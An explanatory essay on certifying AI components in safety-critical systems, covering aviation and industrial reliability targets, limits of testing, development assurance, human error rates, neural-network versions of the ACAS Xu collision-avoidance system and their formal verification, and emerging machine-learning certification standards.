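# Reliability and Security Standards for AI Components in Safety-Critical Systems

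## What safety-critical systems demand, and how it is certified

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause comparable harm. Examples include flight controls, reactor shutdown systems, car brakes, radiotherapy machines and the protection equipment of a power grid. Before such a system goes into service, a regulator or an independent assessor normally has to certify that it meets a fixed set of requirements. Most of those requirements were written when a machine's behaviour came from its mechanical parts or from rules that programmers wrote. Manufacturers now also want to use AI components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. What a certificate could establish about such a component depends on what certification requires in general, how engineers meet those requirements for ordinary software, and how reliably people do the work that the AI would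 take over or support.

A 2025 incident illustrates the standard of care in civil aviation. On 30 October, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancun to Newark pitched nose-down near Tampa without any command from the pilots. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French air-accident investigators (BEA), reports that the movement lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four cabin crew suffered minor injuries, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, which summarises the US investigators' preliminary report. Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Industry sources quoted in Reuters' *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident*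 (2025) said about 6,000 jets, over half the global fleet, needed a fix.

Regulators required airlines to replace or modify the suspect unit, an elevator aileron computer that drives control surfaces on the tail and wings, before each aircraft's next flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) later replaced its emergency order with *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which restates that deadline and its one exception, up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the job. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a matching order, and its *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that about 550 of the 2,007 aircraft on the US register might need the change, at three hours of labour each. American Machinist's *Airbus Recalls 6,000 A320 Jets* (2025) reported that fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting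 by 1 December. The orders followed a single event in which nobody died. Its cause remains unsettled, and in July 2026 EASA still described a malfunction of the computer only as a possible contributing factor. EASA acted on the worst case, an elevator movement that exceeds what the airframe can bear.

### Random and systematic failures

Engineers divide failures into random and systematic. A random failure occurs when a part wears out, breaks or is damaged by its surroundings at an unpredictable time. A systematic failure comes from a flaw in specification, design or data, and it recurs whenever the triggering conditions recur. Software has only systematic failures. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, points out that a program is either correct or incorrect with respect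 to its specification, and that its faults are there from the start. Its failures still look random because inputs arrive in an unpredictable order and only some of them trigger a fault. Engineers can therefore speak of a failure rate for software, meaning the expected number of dangerous failures per hour of operation.

The A320 event seems to combine a random failure with a design weakness. If Airbus is right that the sun caused the data corruption, the corruption was a random physical event. But the remedy was to replace version L104 of the computer with L103+, in most cases by rolling back the software. A weakness present in one version and not another is part of the design, so every aircraft with that version has it.

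Redundancy is the classic defence against random failures. The FAA's system safety guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), tells applicants to assume that any single element may fail on any flight, however improbable the failure, and to make sure that no such failure is catastrophic. A second computer gives much less protection against systematic failures, because two copies of a program make the same mistake on the same input. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent parts at once. The FAA therefore counts any set of failures that an applicant cannot show to be independent as one "single failure". Some manufacturers have separate teams write their own versions of the program, but Butler and Finelli object that, at the reliability these systems need, no experiment can show that the versions fail independently.

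A neural network with frozen weights falls on the software side of this division. Its mistakes are systematic, so if one copy misses a cyclist in a certain light, every copy in the fleet will miss that cyclist in the same light.

### The numerical targets

Aviation regulators grade a failure condition by its effect. The worst grade, catastrophic, means multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the aircraft. A catastrophic condition must be "extremely improbable", which the FAA defines as not expected to occur even once in the combined operational life of all aircraft of the type. The European wording, reproduced by the training company Sassofia (2024), limits its average probability to $10^{-9}$ per flight hour, or one in a billion. The customary limits for less severe conditions are $10^{-7}$ (hazardous) and $10^{-5}$ (major).

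The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how the $10^{-9}$ figure was derived. The objective is less than one accident per ten million flight hours from all systems together, or $10^{-7}$ per hour. A large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, a round number that nobody counted. Dividing the objective equally among them gives each condition a limit of $10^{-9}$ per hour. A fleet of 6,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year logs 18 million hours a year, so a failure condition exactly at the limit would occur in that fleet about once in 55 years. The FAA first attached such numbers to its rules in 1982, as designers added more and more safety-critical functions, and it still describes them as a supplement to engineering judgment, not a replacement for it.

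Outside aviation the most general scheme is IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for safety systems that rely on electronics and software. The process industry, the railways and the car manufacturers have derived standards of their own from it. It deals in safety functions, actions a system must perform to reach or keep a safe state, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a vessel climbs too high. Some functions sit idle for years and have to work when the moment comes. For these the relevant measure is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the function does not work when the system calls on it. Others, such as electronic steering, work all the time, and for them engineers use dangerous failures per hour. The standard has four grades, the safety integrity levels (SILs), with a band for each measure:

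| SIL | Low demand (at most once a year): average probability of failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |
| 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |

If the pressure in the vessel rises dangerously once in ten years, and the valve function fails on one demand in a thousand, the vessel will burst about once in 10,000 years. An engineer works backwards from the tolerable frequency of bursts to the required safety integrity level (SIL). The SIL sets the maximum failure rate for the hardware and the methods that developers must use for the software.

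### Why testing cannot establish the targets

The obvious way to show that a component meets a required failure rate is to run it and count failures. Suppose it fails at a constant but unknown rate $\lambda$ per hour, and testers run it for $T$ hours without a failure. The probability of such a run is $e^{-\lambda T}$. Testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, every rate for which this probability is below 5%. Solving $e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05$ gives an upper bound on the failure rate of $\lambda = \ln 20 / T$, or about $3/T$.

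Lowering the bound to $10^{-9}$ per hour takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would need 342 years, and a single failure would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours. Testing can feasibly demonstrate the lower grades of IEC 61508. Continuous operation at SIL 1 requires 300,000 failure-free hours, which a hundred units can accumulate in about four months, while SIL 4 requires 300 million hours. The same rule applies to on-demand functions, with demands counted instead of hours, so SIL 2 requires 300 demands without failure and SIL 4 requires 30,000.

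Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would wait, on average, for the first failure of a system that met a target failure probability of $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour flight. With one specimen, the wait would be $10^{10}$ hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 specimens, it would still be 114 years, and they add that the price of such systems rarely allows more than ten specimens.

Engineers can estimate a program's future reliability by fitting a curve to the fall in its failure probability as bugs are fixed, but reaching the reliability target this way could take far too long. In an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, the failure probability of one program dropped from 0.98 per input after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. A flight-control program that takes ten inputs a second must get down to about $3 \times 10^{-15}$ per input to meet the target. The fitted curve reaches that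 level after 23 fixes, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take some 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, the estimated time to find the last bug needed ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Retraining a network on the cases it got wrong is a similar cycle, but it can also spoil answers that were right before.

Butler and Finelli's paper identifies one exception, for systems that handle few inputs, each of which testers can replay quickly. These systems need far less testing because the amount required depends on the number of inputs. If a test takes a tenth of a second, a system with one input an hour needs about 32 years of testing for the same target, and a system with one input a month needs 16 days. Butler and Finelli warn that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, so these figures are optimistic.

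Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined evidence other than testing, such as redundancy and good engineering practice. They concluded that combining these kinds of evidence supports a stronger claim, but often one still several orders of magnitude short of the dependability required. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found the basic message still valid. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but doubts about whether the simulator behaves like the real environment, and whether the check on each answer is correct, then limit what can be claimed. They reject the fixed ceilings that others have read into their work, such as $10^{-4}$ failures per demand. In their view, the limit for each system depends on the evidence available. Nuclear regulators, however,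 do cap what an applicant may claim for software.

Both doubts are serious for AI components. The $3/T$ rule assumes that test inputs arrive as they will in service, but the inputs a model receives in use often differ from its training data, a problem called distribution shift. A test set collected along with the training data tends to have the same gaps. For a task such as recognising a tumour, someone also has to know the right answer for every test case.

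### What developers do instead

Since nobody can measure a rate of $10^{-9}$ in advance, aviation relies on development assurance, which is confidence based on the process of specifying, building and checking a component. DO-178C, published in 2011 by the standards body RTCA, is the governing document for airborne software. It has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives, 30 of which require verification by someone other than the item's developer.

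Developers turn the requirements that the aircraft's designers have placed on the software into high-level requirements, then into low-level ones detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them without further information. They record links in both directions, so that every requirement leads to the code that implements it and every piece of code leads back to a requirement. Reviewers check each stage against the one before. Testers then write tests from the requirements, including tests with abnormal inputs, and measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests exercise. At Level C the tests must run every statement, and at Level B they must also take every decision both ways.

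Level A also requires modified condition/decision coverage, which means the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, a program might deploy the ground spoilers if the pilot has armed them and either the wheels are spinning or the landing gear carries weight. These three yes-or-no conditions make eight combinations, but four tests can be enough if, for each condition, two of the tests differ only in that condition and give different results. If the tests leave some code unexecuted, developers must find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

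None of this produces a failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's reason for leaving out reliability models, which is that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". IEC 61508 is less consistent. According to the same paper, it highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at SIL 4, but states elsewhere that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way.

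Littlewood and Strigini think that good practices such as reviews and proofs, which aim to remove every fault, raise the probability that a program is perfect. That is a different claim from saying that it fails less than once in a billion hours, and standards that tie a list of practices to a failure rate blur the two. Littlewood and Strigini find it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still do not agree on what reliability one may claim for software built to a given SIL. The US National Academies make the related point that even an organisation with the very best process can produce seriously flawed software. Some practitioners reply that assigning probabilities to design faults wastes effort and invites self-delusion. Others use the impossibility of measuring $10^{-9}$ to defend certification as it stands. Littlewood and Strigini answer that one can only settle which practices are better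 by asking which lead to fewer accidents, and that this is already a question about frequencies. This seems right, but it gives regulators who must decide now no better method than the present one.

The process is also much weaker at checking whether the requirements are right than at checking code against them. The software that pushed down the noses of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019, in crashes that killed 346 people, broadly did what its specification called for, but the specification let it act on a single sensor.

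### What a learned component breaks

Suppose a network receives images from a camera on an aircraft's nose and reports whether the runway ahead is clear. Its developers can write a high-level requirement that it detect any vehicle on the runway within two kilometres, in stated weather. They cannot write the low-level requirements, because nobody can specify which arrangements of pixels are a vehicle, and this is why they use a network in the first place. The training images take the place of the missing requirements. If those images include no snowploughs, reviewing the written requirements will not reveal the omission.

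Tracing to requirements also fails for neural networks, because the behaviour that matters depends on millions of weights. The program that runs the network is short and consists mostly of multiplications and additions. An engineer can easily trace it to a requirement, but that requirement will be "multiply these numbers". No single weight implements the detection of vehicles, so a reviewer learns nothing by reading the weights, and nobody can identify a group of weights that serves no requirement and should be removed.

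Structural coverage fails in a more misleading way, because it gives a perfect score. A typical network has hardly any branches, so one image runs nearly every line of its code. A handful of images will satisfy even the Level A criterion, but the testers will learn almost nothing about the network.

Ordinary testing also assumes that software treats similar inputs alike, which does not hold for neural networks. If a program handles all airspeeds between 100 and 200 knots with the same branch, a test at 150 is evidence of how it will behave at 149 and 151. A network can give opposite answers for two images that look identical to a person, so a correct answer on one is only weak evidence that it will get the other right. When a programmer changes one module of conventional software, engineers can work out which tests to repeat, but retraining a network may change every weight at once, so they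 have to repeat all the tests.

Much of the usual assurance process still applies to neural networks. Developers can control versions, prove that the program finishes in time, verify the code that does the arithmetic, and state what the larger system must do. If the network takes a few numerical inputs instead of an image, they can also say what the output should be over the whole range of inputs. In the hard cases, they lose the step-by-step link from requirement to behaviour, and the standards offer little to replace it. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, for example, advises against using AI for fault correction from SIL 2 upward. Developers can still use statistical testing, subject to the $3/T$ rule.

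### Why security is a separate demand

Every figure so far is an average over the inputs that happen to occur. An attacker looks for an input that makes the system fail and then presents it, so a good average does not protect the system from attack.

A model that errs on one input in a million would be more accurate than most image classifiers are on realistic data. At ten images a second, it would process 36,000 an hour and make an error about every 28 hours. If every error were dangerous, the rate would be 36 million times the target of $10^{-9}$ per hour. A designer can reduce the danger, for instance by having the system ignore a detection that appears in one frame and vanishes in the next. Such a filter might make the risk of accidents tolerable.

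An attacker with a copy of the model can try random inputs until one makes it fail. By the same arithmetic as for the clean test run, three million tries give a 95% chance of success, and at a thousand tries a second they take 50 minutes. If the developers improve the model a thousandfold, to one error in a billion, the search takes 35 days. An attacker who can read the weights does not need to search at random, because he can calculate which small changes to an image push the model towards a wrong answer. An input that an attacker has chosen to make a model fail is called an adversarial input. He can present the same one in frame after frame, which defeats the filter, and to every vehicle or aircraft that uses the same model.

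In aviation safety analysis, the FAA has applicants consider external events such as gusts, lightning and bird strikes, but explicitly excludes sabotage and other intentional acts. Separate documents on airworthiness security, including DO-326 and DO-356, cover those. Certification that a failure is extremely improbable therefore does not address whether someone could cause it deliberately.

For industrial plants, the corresponding standard is IEC 62443, a series on the security of automation and control systems. It defines four security levels by the threat each protects against. Level 1 covers casual or accidental violations. Level 2 covers deliberate attacks by simple means, with few resources, general skills and low motivation. Level 3 covers attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources, moderate motivation and specific knowledge of control systems. Level 4 covers attackers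 with the same means and knowledge but extensive resources and high motivation. The plant owner divides the plant into zones, sets a target level for each, and compares it with the level the equipment can provide and the level the installation actually achieves.

This scheme does not include probabilities, which would be hard to estimate because the frequency of attacks depends on what attackers want and what they have recently learned. A SIL and a security level measure different things, so a high grade on one implies nothing about the other. The technical requirements of IEC 62443 cover matters such as who may log in, whether data have changed in transit, and which zones may communicate. An adversarial input such as a sticker on a road sign can meet all of these requirements, because it enters through the camera like any other road sign.

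### How reliable people are

Against one failure in a billion hours, human performance looks poor. Specialists in human-reliability analysis, a field that grew up around nuclear power, estimate the probability that a person gets a given task wrong. The best-known handbook, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1983, uses 0.003 for many ordinary slips, such as skipping an item in a long written procedure. A later and simpler method for the same regulator, SPAR-H, starts from 0.01 for a diagnosis and 0.001 for an action. HEART, which Jeremy Williams introduced in Britain in the 1980s, gives a starting value for each type of task:

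| Type of task (HEART) | Probability of error |
|---|---|
| Totally unfamiliar, done at speed, with no real idea of the consequences | 0.55 |
| Complex, needing much understanding and skill | 0.16 |
| Fairly simple, done quickly or with scant attention | 0.09 |
| Routine, highly practised, rapid | 0.02 |
| Changing the state of a system by following procedures, with some checking | 0.003 |
| Completely familiar, well designed, with time to correct mistakes | 0.0004 |

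An analyst then multiplies the value to account for bad conditions. A severe shortage of time can multiply it by up to 11, raising 0.003 to 0.033. The values are rough and rest on a mixture of experiments, plant records and expert judgment. The published range for the 0.003 entry is 0.0008 to 0.007.

These human error rates are per task, while the aviation target is per hour for equipment, so dividing one by the other doesn't show that people are a million times worse. A pilot who skips a checklist item usually notices, or the other pilot does, and most slips are harmless. Regulators also allow for human limits. The FAA accepts crew procedures as one of its techniques for fail-safe design, but a failure that leaves the crew too overloaded to do their tasks accurately already counts as hazardous.

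Choosing a target for AI is awkward because a network can replace either equipment or a person. If it replaces a piece of equipment, the equipment's target seems the natural one to apply. If it replaces a person, there is no existing target, only a human baseline, which is the measured error or accident rate of the people who do the job now.

### Three ways to set acceptable risk

The choice among these measures depends partly on which general criterion a regulator follows. The $10^{-9}$ rule is an absolute target. It treats every applicant alike and ignores both cost and what the new system replaces. Its weakness, discussed in most of the literature above, is that nobody can demonstrate that complex software meets the target.

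British law mainly uses a second criterion, that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable. This goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment under which an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a monitoring device lowers the yearly risk of death for each of 1,000 workers by one in 100,000. Over 20 years it prevents 0.2 deaths on average, a benefit of £400,000 if a prevented death is valued at £2 million. A device at £500,000 would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the employer would still have to buy it because its cost is not grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, also sets outer limits. It regards a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 for workers, or one in 10,000 for the public, as intolerable at almost any benefit,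 and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Under this criterion, an operator may also have to explain why they did not install an AI component that would reduce the risk at modest cost.

French railway engineers supplied the third criterion, that a new system must be globally at least as good as the one it replaces. This criterion is attractive for AI and requires much less evidence than the absolute target. Showing with 95% confidence that a component errs less often than a person who gets one task in a thousand wrong takes 3,000 faultless trials (more if it makes some mistakes), whereas the absolute target takes three billion hours. But the comparison needs a trustworthy human baseline on the same tasks, and for many jobs nobody has measured one. An average can also hide a change in who bears the risk. A system that halves total deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths passes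 a global test, though pedestrians may not consider it an improvement. A model's errors also repeat across every copy, whereas people's errors are largely independent.

Littlewood and Strigini considered what to do when no evidence can show that a system meets its requirement. One can decline to deploy the system, deploy it with limited confidence that it meets the requirement, or set a less stringent requirement, at least for the early years of operation. They thought this decision should be made publicly, in "socio-political terms of acceptable risk", rather than by claiming more than the technical evidence can prove.

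## A neural network for aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes the position and speed of a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and advises a turn if the two might collide. Researchers have tried to replace its central table of precomputed scores with neural networks, and those networks have become the standard test case for mathematical proofs about AI components. They are an unusually easy case because they are small and every input is a physical quantity such as a distance. The table also gives the intended answer at 120 million points, whereas the developers of a runway detector have only labelled photographs.

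### From a table to 45 networks

The table covers seven quantities: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. For each combination of their values, it stores a score for each of five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. The designers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each advisory changes the probabilities of what happens next. A computer works backwards from the possible outcomes, scoring each advisory by its immediate penalty and the expected penalty from what follows. In flight, the system looks up the nearest point in the table and picks the advisory with the best score.

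The full table takes hundreds of gigabytes. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) starts from a version thinned by a factor of 180, which still holds 600 million scores and needs over 2 GB. Older certified avionics would need a representation smaller than about 120 MB, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. A single network with about 600,000 parameters approximated the table in 2.4 MB. It chose a different advisory from the table at 2% of the points, whereas decision trees of up to 100 MB differed at more than 6%.

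But the network took 50 times as long as a table lookup, and the system may have to handle 30 intruders within a second. The researchers therefore trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine vertical-separation times and five previous advisories. Each takes the other five quantities as inputs, and only one runs at a time. In the version that became the test case, each network has 300 neurons in six hidden layers and about 13,000 parameters, and all 45 fit in less than 3 MB.

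Julian and colleagues compared a similar set of networks with the table in 10 million simulated encounters. The first set produced 25% more near-collisions than the table. After two changes to the training data, the rate fell to $1.451 \times 10^{-4}$ per encounter, compared with $1.472 \times 10^{-4}$ for the table. If all encounters count equally, these rates correspond to 1,451 and 1,472 near-collisions, a difference that could be due to chance. The final networks also reversed the direction of their advised turns slightly more often.

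The networks are a research prototype, and the standard for certified equipment almost certainly uses the tables instead. An RTCA agenda (2021) lists approval of that standard, DO-386, for 9 September 2020, and EUROCAE's *ED-275 Vol. II* (2020) describes the algorithms in its European counterpart. Two years earlier, Julian and colleagues had called neural networks in certified safety-critical avionics "unprecedented", and engineers who have since proposed networks for ACAS Xu still present them as a replacement for the tables.

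### How to prove a property of a network

Simulation, however long, checks a finite number of inputs. Formal verification covers every input in a region, including those between the test points. It starts from a property, written as bounds on the inputs and a requirement on the outputs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, give the following property for an intruder close ahead and approaching:

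- The distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet.
- The intruder's bearing is within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, and its heading is almost exactly opposite.
- The aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.
- Required output: "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. (In these networks the lowest score wins.)

The verifier then searches for a counterexample, an input that satisfies the bounds but breaks the requirement. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

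This is feasible because each neuron follows one of two linear formulas. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies the ReLU function, $\max(0, z)$, which leaves a positive sum unchanged (the neuron is active) and replaces a negative one with zero (the neuron is inactive). Once the state of every neuron is fixed, the whole network is linear, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm, can decide whether any input satisfies all the constraints.

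Take a toy network with one input $x$, the distance to an intruder in kilometres, and two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ 3 - 2x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x - 1), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

Suppose the system gives an alert when $y$ is at least 1, and the property is that it always does so for $x$ between 0 and 2. Tests at 0, 1 and 2 kilometres give outputs of 3, 1 and 1, so all three pass. A verifier instead looks for an $x$ in this range with $y < 1$, and splits the problem by the states of the two neurons:

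| $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Range of $x$ | Output $y$ | Can $y$ be below 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | 0 to 1 | $3 - 2x$ | no |
| active | active | 1 to 1.5 | $2 - x$ | yes |
| inactive | active | 1.5 to 2 | $x - 1$ | yes |
| inactive | inactive | none | | no |

At $x = 1.5$ the output is only 0.5, so the property is false, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on that input. If retraining doubles the weight on the second neuron, the output becomes $y = h_1 + 2h_2$. The three possible cases then give $3 - 2x$, exactly 1, and $2x - 2$. None of these falls below 1 in its range, so the property holds for every distance from 0 to 2 kilometres.

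Two neurons give four cases, but 300 give $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Their algorithm, Reluplex, avoids most of the splits. It treats a neuron's values before and after the ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows them to violate the ReLU relation. It repairs these violations one at a time during the simplex search, and splits a neuron into its two cases only after five repairs. It also keeps narrowing the range of each variable. In the toy network, if $x$ lies between 0 and 1, the second neuron can never be active, so it needs no split. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about a tenth of the neurons often determined which case applied to each of the others.

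### What Reluplex found

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, some on nearly all the networks and some on only one. The hours are totals over the networks for which Reluplex reached an answer.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: score of "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | held on 41, timed out on 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | held on 1, failed on 35 | 23 |
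| 3. Intruder close ahead, approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | held | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder close ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | held | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | held | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | held | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | failed | 11 |
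| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": strong left | 1 | held | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away, after a different advisory: "clear of conflict" | 1 | held | 5.5 |

Property 2 failed because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, and the 36 tested were those for which the previous advisory was a turn. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable, so the mistake was in the property. The failure of Property 8 exposed a real defect, an input for which the network's advisory was inconsistent with the table. Simulations had already shown signs of the discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

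The researchers also tested the network against adversarial inputs, checking whether a small change to a given input could alter the advisory. At three of five test points, Reluplex proved that no change of up to 0.1 in any input could alter it. At the other two, it found a change of 0.05 or less that did. These guarantees apply only around the chosen points. Katz and colleagues could prove a similar guarantee for all inputs at once only on smaller networks.

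### What verifiers can do now

Verifiers have since become much faster. Developers compare them every year in a competition called VNN-COMP, which still includes the ten ACAS Xu properties as 186 problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186, proving 139 and refuting 47, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Reluplex had needed an average of 2.7 hours per network to prove the first property.

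The best tools now push ranges through the network layer by layer on graphics processors, and split the problem only where the resulting bounds are too loose to prove the property. In the repaired toy network, an $x$ between 0 and 2 puts $h_1$ between 0 and 3 and $h_2$ between 0 and 1. These ranges put the output between 0 and 5, which doesn't prove that it is at least 1. If the tool cuts the range of $x$ in half, the lower half gives an output between 1 and 3, which proves the property for that half. The tools also track how the neurons vary together, which gives tighter bounds than separate ranges.

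Verification tools can now answer narrow questions about networks with a few million parameters. On two image classifiers with 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters, some 200 to 300 times as many as an ACAS Xu network, the winning tool settled 160 of 200 problems within 100 seconds each, proving 127 and refuting 33. The competition also included problems on image generators with between 500,000 and 68 million parameters. The two best tools settled 20 of 21, but these networks had only five inputs that could vary. A network's size is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Vision transformers, which use the same basic architecture as language models, were so hard to verify that the competition used versions with only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters.

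A network that can be analysed may still be too unreliable to certify for a safety function. Ladner and colleagues report results for classifiers that were trained to make proofs easier and that sort small photographs into ten categories. One classified 84% of the test images correctly, but the verifier could prove for only 66% that its answer would stay the same if every colour value changed by up to 2 (on a scale of 255). Another, trained for changes of up to 8, classified 57% correctly, and the verifier could prove that its correct answer would hold under such changes for 35%.

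### What a proof leaves open

A proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down, as the head-on property above shows. At the stated speeds the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet they would meet in less than a second. Even an immediate strong turn would move an aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time. The proof establishes that the network gives an alert in this region, but not that the alert comes early enough to prevent a collision.

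Proving that the aircraft miss each other requires closed-loop verification, which includes the aircraft's motion. The verifier starts from a set of possible positions and finds every advisory the network might issue there. It then calculates where each advisory could take the aircraft during the next second, and repeats this until the intruder has passed or a collision becomes possible. The previous advisory determines which of the 45 networks runs next, so the verifier must also track which network is in use. The result depends on assumptions about flight, so an encounter that was proved safe may not be if the aircraft turns more slowly or the remote pilot reacts later than the model allows.

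An alternative is to find a set of states that the system can never leave. The verifier checks that every state in the set is safe and that one step from any of them ends in the set. If both are true, the system stays safe for as long as it runs. VNN-COMP 2026 included 12 problems of this kind, and three tools settled them all, but the systems had only two to six state variables and the networks had at most about 4,000 parameters.

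Another gap is that the proofs usually assume exact real numbers, while computers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of nearly every operation. In the repaired toy network, the output is exactly 1 for every $x$ between 1 and 1.5. With less simple weights, rounding could push it to 0.9999999, and the system would stay silent despite the proof. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit this. They developed an efficient search for inputs that violate a robustness claim that a verifier had supposedly proved, and constructed networks that make another type of verifier give wrong answers.

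Reluplex is also vulnerable to rounding error. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error at regular intervals and corrected it when it grew too large, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct result. The remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, both in the verifier and in its model of the network. The developers of PyRAT, one of the three tools that solved all the ACAS Xu problems, claim that it is sound in this sense when it runs on ordinary processors. The guarantee must also hold for the hardware and software on the aircraft, because adding numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the result. For this reason, Ladner and colleagues specified a single software version for checking counterexamples, but they concede that borderline cases still have no answer that holds for every implementation.

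Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including the winner, which did so once. The runner-up, which had no such errors, was written mostly by an AI coding tool over two months. A manufacturer seeking approval under DO-178C would need evidence that a verifier works before relying on its answers. The manufacturer can easily check a counterexample by running the network, but must trust the tool's claim that none exists unless the tool also produces a proof that a simpler program can check. The organisers want to require such proofs eventually.

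The hardest limit on verification is the need for a precise specification. For ACAS Xu, "an intruder close ahead" translates into bounds on a distance and two angles. No such bounds are available for camera images, such as those the runway detector uses. This is also a central difficulty for "guaranteed safe AI", a family of proposals to prove much larger systems safe. Verifiers of image networks usually check instead that the answer stays the same when the pixels of a particular image change slightly. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses camera movements, which are closer to what happens in service, but the example given is a movement of a hundredth of a millimetre.

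Another approach puts a second network in front of the first to generate camera images from a few meaningful inputs. A benchmark for an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway does this with four inputs: the distance from the centre line, the heading error, and two numbers that represent variation in the surroundings. An engineer can then state a property in terms of the aircraft's position. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and someone would still have to show that these include whatever the real camera will capture.

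## Aviation rules for machine learning, and the second pilot

Many of the learned components that manufacturers want, such as runway or obstacle detectors, have no specification as precise as that of ACAS Xu. A joint committee of the engineering society SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE is therefore writing a standard for how developers must build and check them. The committee, called G-34 at SAE and WG-114 at EUROCAE, began the work in 2019.

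The committee first published a gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), which reviewed existing aerospace standards and explained why developers cannot rely on them for machine learning. It raised the requirements and tracing problems described earlier, as well as an integration problem, because conventional equipment that receives a network's output has to allow for that output sometimes being wrong. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) then compared other standards and guidelines with the committee's list of objectives for learned components and found that only three covered more than half of the list.

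### The life cycle in the draft standard

The new standard is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 at SAE. It leaves the existing rules for aircraft systems, software and hardware in place and adds a stage between them. That stage deals with a "machine learning constituent", which means one or more models and the processing of their input and output data. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe the steps, as they stood in a 2025 draft, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

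Developers first define the operational design domain, the conditions under which the system is meant to work. For the detector, these might be daylight, visibility of at least five kilometres, a certain range of approach angles, and dry, wet or snow-covered runways. They also write requirements for the constituent as a whole, such as the share of vehicles it must detect at two kilometres.

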